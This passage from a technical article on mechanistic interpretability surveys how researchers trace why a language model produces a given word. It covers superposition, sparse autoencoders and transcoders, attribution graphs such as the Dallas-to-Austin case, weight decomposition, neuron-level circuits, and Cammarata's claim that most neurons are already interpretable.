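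The third difficulty is confounding, where two things occur together because something else causes both. A brain cell may fire before a certain word only because the speaker is paying attention, and attention may also affect which word the speaker says. Overwriting one activation in a model rules out confounding because everything before that activation stays unchanged. The weights also stay fixed during the experiment, so the model cannot relearn a lost ability as an injured brain might.

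A word's causes remain spread out even when every neuron can be measured exactly. If 20,000 neurons each contribute a little to "Austin", perfect access gives an accurate list of 20,000 small numbers. Removing noise can even make the list longer, because it reveals contributions that would have been too weak to detect in a brain.

Redundancy also remains, and in one respect it resembles what happens in brains. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models with many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. When they switched off part of a model, other components sometimes changed their behaviour and took over its function. Recovery in a brain can involve new learning, but a model can recover within a single run, without any change to its weights, because later layers compute their outputs from the stream, which changes when a part is missing. So if switching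 off a neuron leaves the word unchanged, that doesn't prove the neuron had no part in producing it, just as a patient's recovery doesn't prove that the damaged tissue had no function.

Complete access to a system also doesn't settle the level at which to describe it. Jonas and Kording observe that anyone who knew the chip contained adders could have gone looking for them. Nobody has a list of such parts for a language model, so researchers have to propose the parts and test them at the same time. But they have better experiments than the lesions in the chip study. Patching between the Dallas and Oakland prompts, for example, isolates the part of the processing that depends on the city. This is close to what Jonas and Kording wanted when they asked for tasks that involve a single kind of computation.

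Finding a location can also be a useful first step toward a higher-level explanation. Rumana gives the example of how people stop a movement they have already begun. Brain scans linked this ability to an area in the right frontal lobe. The location explained little by itself, but it led scientists to examine the area's connections. In 2004, two of them proposed that the area's signal catches up with the command to move by taking a shorter route. A researcher who finds neurons that matter for "Austin" can examine their connections much faster, because the model's weights specify exactly what each neuron reads and writes. A person may be able to make sense of a single neuron's weights, or only of the weights of a larger pattern, depending on how the model has divided the computation among its neurons.

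## The view that causes lie in learned features

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common, but often there is nothing obvious. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, give the example of a polysemantic neuron, one that represents both "Japan" and "sadness". If ablating this neuron lowered the logit of "Austin", researchers would know that the neuron mattered, but not what it contributed.

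Larger parts of the network, such as attention heads and whole MLP blocks, also play many unrelated roles in different texts, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wanted smaller units. Like much of the field, they trained a second network to find them. The units it learns are called features, and ideally each stands for one concept.

### How a network can hold more concepts than neurons

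Jin and Harrasse estimate that language models have upwards of 100 million neurons but need to represent billions of concepts. A model that gave every concept its own neuron would run out. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model instead gives each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and lets the directions overlap slightly. (Some researchers dispute the best-known evidence for this.)

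The hypothesis relies on the fact that a layer of n neurons, when n is large, has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√n in size, and the chance that its size exceeds a small number ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). So at least e^(nε²/4) directions can fit with every pair's dot product smaller than ε in size. For 10,000 neurons and ε = 0.1, that is about 70 billion directions, with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular.

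When a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts can interfere with one another. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent Texas, Japan and sadness. It can give each concept its own direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. Later layers read a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction.

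| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for Texas | Reading for Japan | Reading for sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Japan | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sadness | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Texas and Japan | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only one concept is present, the wrong readings for the other two are negative, so a later neuron that turns negative numbers into zero removes them. When Texas and Japan occur together, the reading for each falls to half its proper size. If all three concepts occurred together, they would cancel and the layer would look empty.

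So superposition works only if few concepts are present at a time. In the layer with 10,000 neurons, 100 active features would disturb each reading by about 0.1, which a threshold can remove. If 10,000 features were active, the disturbance would be about 1, as large as the signal. Most concepts are in fact absent from most sentences.

Both neurons in the table are polysemantic, so neither represents Japan alone. Setting neuron 1 to zero when only Japan is present lowers the reading for Japan from 1 to 0.75 and also changes the readings for the other two concepts. If language models work like this, ablating single neurons will disturb many concepts slightly without isolating any of them.

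### Training a network to find features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. It has far more features than the vectors it studies have dimensions. For each vector x that the language model produces, its encoder takes the dot product of x with one learned vector per feature and sets negative results to zero. These are the feature activations. Its decoder then multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's output vector and adds up the results to get a reconstruction of x. In the simplest version, training minimises

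loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

over a very large number of vectors. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features, with λ setting the balance. Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for. Afterwards, people or other language models read the passages on which each feature is active and give it a label such as "Texas".

A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder, which Dunefsky and others used to trace circuits in 2024, takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Its features therefore stand in for the block's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(i) is the stream that enters the MLP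 block at layer i and m(i) is the block's true output, then

f(i) = JumpReLU(E(i) x(i))

m̂(i) = D(1→i) f(1) + D(2→i) f(2) + … + D(i→i) f(i)

Here f(i) lists the feature activations, E(i) is the encoder matrix, and each D is a decoder matrix from one layer to another. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between m(i) and m̂(i) across the layers, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its output vectors, then applies tanh. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features, and strengthening an already strong feature increases it only slightly.

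Explanations are shorter when a transcoder's features can write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which each Copenhagen feature activated the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token. Its training used about 16 billion tokens of text. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with two million features for a much smaller open model, with two billion parameters, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres.

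### Computing an attribution graph

Replacing the output of every MLP block with the transcoder's output produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely next token half the time. This is impressive for a network with entirely different units, but small errors in early layers grow in later ones, making the replacement model too unreliable for explaining a particular word.

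So for each prompt they build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and save the weights that each attention head gave to each position, the factors by which the model rescaled the stream, and the gap between m(i) and m̂(i) at every layer and position. The local model uses the transcoder's features, adds the saved gaps back as constants called error terms, and keeps the attention weights and rescaling factors at their saved values. Its output on this prompt matches the original's exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

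Fixing the attention weights makes the arithmetic between features linear, because a head then only multiplies by constants and adds. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then

edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight(s → t)

where the weight covers every route from the output vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, whether straight along the stream or through attention heads. A backward pass from t gives all of its incoming edges at once. Unlike the attribution scores for ordinary neurons, these edges are exact, though they are exact for the local replacement model and not necessarily for the original.

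Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature which promotes the token "Austin" receives 4.0 from Texas features, 2.5 from features that promote capitals, 0.5 directly from Dallas features and 1.0 from error terms. Its total input is 8.0, of which Texas supplies half. If Dallas features supply 80% of the input to the Texas features, and the Austin feature supplies 60% of the input to the "Austin" logit, the route through Texas gives Dallas an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The direct connection from Dallas adds (0.5/8.0) × 0.6, or about 0.04. In general, if A is the matrix of these shares, with negative edges converted to positive, the influence along paths of every length is

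A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, while the default settings left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. After pruning, researchers group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups.

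### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" by way of Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capitals features both activated features that promote "Austin" and also raised the logit of "Austin" directly. The shortcut consisted of positive connections straight from Dallas features to Austin features.

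The labels simplify what the features respond to. One of the Texas features is active on text about law and government in Texas, although the question isn't about law. The graph also contains a late feature that is active when "Austin" is a likely next token and makes that token less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

To test the graph, they labelled and grouped the features, then forced each group in turn to a negative multiple of its normal value in the original model, which is a stronger intervention than zero ablation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the capitals group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the capitals group but not the Texas features. When they inhibited the capitals group itself, the model produced words that were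 not capitals.

The most informative experiment replaced the Texas features with California ones. The researchers first traced the Oakland version of the prompt and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps, involving places that are not US states, also changed the answer but needed stronger activation.

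Damage to almost any important part of a model can stop it from producing "Austin", but it is hard to see why random damage would produce "Sacramento". The swap is therefore good evidence that something like a representation of the state contributes to the answer, though it does not show how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run. The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they seem. The intervention holds earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes to the model's output.

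The experiment didn't identify the neurons behind the answer. Activating the California features adds vectors to the outputs of MLP blocks, and many combinations of neuron activations could have produced the same vectors. On the view that causes lie in features, the experiment didn't need to identify the neurons, because "Texas" explains the word better than a list of neurons would. Arora and colleagues have since repeated the capital task with neurons.

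### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some failures come from the error terms. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. An error term has no incoming edges and no label, so tracing stops there. In one example, a user asked Claude in garbled spelling and capitals for a program that searches for passwords, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

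The graphs also fail to explain attention. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". As expected, the graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the attention heads attended to that word rather than another, because the method takes the attention weights as given. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended led from the letter B in the list of options to the letter B in the answer, but omitted the step that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases failing to explain attention makes the graphs "essentially useless".

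The graphs also show only active features, although a word can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the features for being unable to answer would otherwise have been active. Researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Otherwise, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

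Learned features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. This is called feature splitting, and the two-neuron example suggests one way training could encourage it. When Texas and Japan occur together, the vector (0.5, 0.87) has length 1. An autoencoder can describe it with two features, each at activation 1, or with a single new feature for "Texas and Japan" at activation 1. Using the single feature halves the sparsity penalty. If the pair is common enough, training may favour the new feature even though the language model represents the two concepts separately.

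Finally, the replacement model may compute the right output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of ablating the first, so it is a useful but imprecise guide to that effect.

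For example, when Claude was given "36+59=", it used one set of features to work out the last digit and others to estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but Claude answered 91.

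### The case for using it anyway

Lindsey and colleagues call the method a "stepping stone" and do not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best way of understanding models in the long run. They present their cases as existence proofs. The Dallas experiment shows that a model can go through an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and this holds even though three-quarters of prompts gave no satisfying account. They also argue that people should judge the method, like a microscope, by what it helps them discover.

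Supporters of this view mainly argue that attribution graphs can suggest hypotheses nobody had thought of. With patching, a researcher can test for a Texas step only after thinking of it. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of their results surprised them. When the method works, an experienced user can find the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing that picture takes longer.

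Ameisen and colleagues also compared features with neurons. Because higher activations are easier to interpret, they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, and they tried a range of thresholds. Features did better on every measure, including how easily a language model could interpret them. They still expect graphs built from raw neurons to yield "plenty of interesting insights".

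These replies are convincing when a graph leads to an intervention that changes the word as predicted. They don't justify inferring that a cause is absent from the model because it is absent from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues accept this, and if their method found nothing dangerous in a model, they would treat that as only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Open models and the tracing of attention

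At first only Anthropic could trace Claude in this way. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of open models, including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and a website run by Neuronpedia where anyone can explore the graphs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google then released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders are still harder to provide, and the release page *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists them only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. The library *CLT-Forge* (2026) makes them easier to train. According to Jin and Harrasse, it can fit 1.5 million features for a Llama model with one billion parameters on eight processors.

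Other researchers have extended the graphs to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma-3-4b-it, using a separate transcoder for each layer and human experts to pick out the final circuit. Later work has often kept the basic restrictions. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses error terms and fixed attention patterns, and limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

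There has been more progress on attention. A head's score for a pair of positions, before the softmax function turns scores into weights, depends on the stream at both. If one writes each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = sum over i and j of (activation of i) × (activation of j) × weight(i, j)

where feature i is at the position that receives information and feature j at the position that may supply it. (The full sum also has bias and error terms.) Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to return to Aunt Sally. They found that one group of heads copies "Aunt" to the position of the first "Sally", where features then mark the word as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, and bring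 "Sally" forward. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what these heads could read at "Sally", the model guessed common names for aunts instead.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features for "correct answer" on the option with 1945. In a question about whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question fitted and others when it didn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

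The extension has its own limitations. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through MLP blocks are no longer linear. They also couldn't fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other words. Their scores explain why a head attended to a word but don't automatically show why it didn't attend to the others. Both are needed because a head's attention to one position also depends on how strongly it is drawn to the rest.

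Another approach replaces the attention layers too. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained many simple heads to imitate each attention layer. Only a few of these heads are active at any token, and each writes in a single direction. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined them with transcoders. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, its website can now make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and it has published a version of the Dallas graph with nodes for attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which heads compare positions into a few interpretable parts, to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

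### Looking for the units in the weights

A transcoder is a different network from the one it imitates, so it may be able to compute things that the original could not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting each of the model's own weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. A subcomponent detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. The down matrix of an MLP block is already a sum of this kind, with one piece per neuron. The new method looks for other ways to divide the matrix, in which a piece may read a combination of neurons.

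Training favours divisions in which the model needs few subcomponents for any given input. It must also be possible to weaken or remove the unneeded ones in any combination without changing the output, which is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one subcomponent raises the logit of "his" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so an ordinary ablation would miss their effects, but removing only the second might change the word. The method therefore includes an adversary, a procedure that searches for the combination of partial removals that changes the output most.

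Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Subcomponents did not split when more were available. As the researchers raised the number available eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every available feature. Many near-copies of one subcomponent would fail the adversary's test, because switching several of them on together would make the output too large.

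Their main example is the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One pathway uses attention in the last layer to carry female gender information from "princess" to "lost". A second pathway detects the verb and promotes pronouns. Removing a single subcomponent from the first pathway makes "his" the most likely next word.

When the researchers searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce "her" with everything else removed, they found that six were enough. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the whole model, and would be an excellent circuit by the usual measure of faithfulness. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents, because the six could not suppress the pathways that lead to other words. A search that took the adversary into account kept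 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 in the adversary's test.

The six subcomponents on the short list are enough to produce the word when the rest of the model is switched off. The long list shows that about 150 are involved when the rest is left on. That second figure depends on how strong the adversary is, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how strong it should be. If it is too strong, it can exploit faint interference from parts that do nothing in an ordinary run.

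The same analysis of "The prince lost" gave 160 subcomponents for "his". Of the 150 from the princess prompt, 95 appeared again at the same positions, but the pathway for femaleness was missing. The smallest set for "his" also had six subcomponents, and when the researchers ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the male pronoun is the model's default, which a list of the causes of "her" would not have shown.

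The decomposition is still rough. When the model uses only the subcomponents marked as necessary at each token, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Some subcomponents appear to be polysemantic, including one in the princess pathway that is active on female names and on a range of scientific text. The graph for "her", like the graphs for Claude, shows how strongly one unit influenced another, but nobody could use it to compute the word without running the model.

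## The view that neurons are the right units

Transcoders and weight decompositions require additional training before they can help explain why a model wrote a word, while the model's own neurons can be used as they are. Neurons also leave no error terms, because their contributions add up exactly to the output of each MLP block. Researchers gave up on them mainly because so many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

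Several groups have since gone back to neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with learned features put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the wrong numbers and scoring them with a noisy method. When they changed both, neurons gave circuits as small and as faithful as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

### Measuring before the down projection

The down matrix turns a layer's neuron activations into the vector that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, and the vector has 4,096 entries. Earlier work on circuits had compared learned features with the entries of this vector. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations instead.

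The choice matters because the down matrix mixes the neurons together. If only one neuron in a layer is active, a single number describes everything the layer is doing before the down projection. Afterwards, that neuron's contribution is spread over nearly all 4,096 output entries, so a circuit made of entries needs most of them to keep its effect. The entries also have no special standing, unlike the activations. In the experiments, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

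### Integrated gradients and RelP

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so ablating them one at a time would take that many runs for a single prompt. Attribution scores avoid this, but the simplest kind, based on the gradient at the actual activation, fails when the margin has levelled off. Suppose the margin rises by 1 for each unit of a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 2.64, removing the neuron would lower the margin by 1, but the gradient is zero and so is the score.

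Integrated gradients deals with this by moving the neuron in steps from its value v′ on a comparison prompt to its actual value v:

score = (v − v′) × (average gradient over the steps)

With v′ = 0 and ten equal steps, three of the ten points fall on the rising part, where the gradient is 1. The average gradient is 0.3, so the score is 2.64 × 0.3 = 0.79. More steps would bring the score closer to the true value of 1, but each step needs its own backward pass through the network.

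RelP needs only one backward pass. It multiplies v − v′ by the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, where certain quantities keep the values they had on this prompt. Arora and colleagues and another group developed the method at about the same time.

| Nonlinear step | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|
| Rescaling of the stream | The factor by which the model divides |
| Attention | The weight each head gives to each position |
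| SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | σ(z) |

For a SwiGLU neuron with gate · x = 2 and up · x = 1.5, σ(2) is 0.88, so RelP treats the activation as 0.88 × (gate · x) × (up · x), which leaves its value at 2.64. If each factor gets credit equal to its value times its gradient, the gate and up sides each get 2.64, and the total credit is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradients wherever the model multiplies two such quantities. Each side then gets 1.32, and the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

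As in attribution graphs, holding the attention weights constant means that the scores miss any contribution a neuron makes to a word by changing where a later head attends. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of neurons in Gemma-2-2B, found that a simple gradient score picked out good candidates but overestimated the effects of large changes to a neuron, because of the rescaling and the reactions of later layers. So the scores are best used for choosing neurons, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the real model.

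### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues tested a circuit by running the original model with every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, and then with every neuron inside it at its average. If m is the logit margin, and "none" means that all the neurons are at their averages, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none))

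Suppose the margin is 4.0 in the whole model and 0.5 when none of the neurons work normally. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. If the model without the circuit gives 0.9, the circuit's completeness is 0.4/3.5, or 0.11. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

The second measure, completeness, helps with overdetermination. If two separate groups of neurons are each enough to produce the right verb, a circuit that contains only one group has perfect faithfulness. But ablating that circuit leaves the other group intact, so the completeness score stays near 1, which shows that the circuit is missing neurons.

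Each prompt stopped just before a verb that had to agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars" it should prefer "have" to "has". The prompts followed four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of prompts for choosing neurons and 40 more for testing them. The two prompts in a pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural.

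With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is fewer than one in two thousand of the model's neurons, and about as many units as it took with sparse autoencoders. With integrated gradients, it had taken somewhat more neurons than features. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found learned features better than neurons on every measure. But Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team set weak neuron activations to zero in this comparison and did not try the same tracing method with neurons in place of features.

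The 200 neurons account only for the choice between two forms of one verb. Anything that raises "are" and "is" equally cancels out of the margin, including whatever makes the model produce a verb at all. The list also contains no attention heads, although something has to carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence. But neurons remained the smallest units when Arora and colleagues chose them without the paired prompts, by comparing each activation with zero, as one would have to do for most words a model writes.

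They also scored the connections between neurons. Among the thousand highest-scoring neurons, keeping about a tenth of the possible connections preserved more than 80% of the behaviour. This worked best when the score for a connection counted only one neuron's direct effect on another, not effects that passed through neurons in between.

### The "say a capital" neuron

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons, using the version of Llama 3.1 8B that answers questions. They wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons met the threshold, a score of at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens.

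Each neuron already had a description from earlier work, in which one language model wrote twenty candidate descriptions and a second tried to predict the neuron's activations from each. From the 257 neurons, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", Texas, Dallas, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found essentially the same groups with learned features in a different model.

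The researchers steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as inhibiting the Dallas features had done in Claude. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's answer.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 stood out in the group for saying a capital. Its description is "'is' when referring to state capitals." It promotes capitals when its activation is negative, which a SwiGLU neuron allows. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 (removing it) to 2 (doubling it) on all 50 questions. For most questions, changing this one activation was enough to make the state the most likely answer instead of the capital, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin."

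This is good evidence against the idea that single neurons are always too small to matter. It also fits the description well, since we would expect a model that has found the state but not its capital to answer with the state. However, the same neuron did this for many states, so it cannot explain why the model wrote "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". That explanation would have to come from the neurons for Dallas and Texas.

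The researchers used their judgement to choose 23 of the 257 neurons. The diagram is neat partly because they chose neurons with clear descriptions. The 234 they left out also had high scores. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Subject-verb agreement and 50 questions about capitals are a small part of what a language model does. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues much more broadly that most neurons, even in the largest open models, are readable as they are, and that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped to build the case against neurons at OpenAI.

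The most famous evidence was the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a detailed Chinese summary of the essay, reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation. Nobody would expect a cat-and-car detector to respond to flames, so that response gives the new description some support beyond the two cases it was meant to reconcile.

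On this account, researchers had misunderstood the neuron because of how they studied it. They used a program to generate the image that activated it most strongly. The model's training set contained many animals, and the program tended to add whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team instead made the program generate images that activate the network much as real photographs do, and looked at what lowered the neuron's activation as well as what raised it.

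The second classic case, and the original example of superposition, was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 and published in 2020. A neuron that detected cars seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network had run out of room and was storing the car signal in unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that no later neuron reads the combination. After tracing and cutting the connections, his team concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as 雷峰网 explains. Detecting these features helps the network recognise both dogs and cars.

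Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones, which can lead to further ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, though someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

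Explanations of this kind are risky because a chain with enough links could connect almost any two concepts. In another of the essay's examples, the chain runs from a neuron's response to rapeseed flowers, through yellow things, round things and dogs in fields, to its response to broccoli. The explanation is convincing only if someone has watched the neuron acquire these responses in that order during training. Cammarata says that he has done this and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

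He also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons. In one layer of InceptionV1, he replaced 480 neurons with 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under superposition, the 10 should have become mixtures of unrelated things, but they stayed readable and became less specific. One of them detected curves at different angles, which had previously taken ten neurons. He reports the same for whole image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable, but he finds 99% to 100% of its neurons easy to interpret when the network uses later design improvements, with no change in size or data.

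### What "90%" counts

The essay's evidence on language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, would count as two poles with one job each. Counting this way is fair because the sign determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, but it is an easier standard to meet than one job per neuron.

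Earlier figures were far lower. In the small model Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The studies used different models, tools and definitions of "interpretable", so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% is due to cleaner neurons.

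Cammarata cautions that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Whether these are one topic or several is partly a matter of taste. Imperfect tools can also make a neuron's responses look more arbitrary than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

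### Modes, and three tests of a description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, reports the measurements promised in the essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of a model's expert activations to zero at every step. This left 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. inneratom-ai did not change the shared expert, which works on every token. Counting that expert, about 18% of the active neurons remained. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. The result comes from one model, and inneratom-ai found that larger models generally need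 more neurons per token.

The loss is an average over a large amount of text. If it started at 2.0, a rise of 2.9% could mean that every correct token became about 6% less probable, or that one token in nineteen fell to a third of its former probability and the rest did not change. The figure is therefore evidence that weak activations matter little on the whole, but they may still have made a difference to a particular word.

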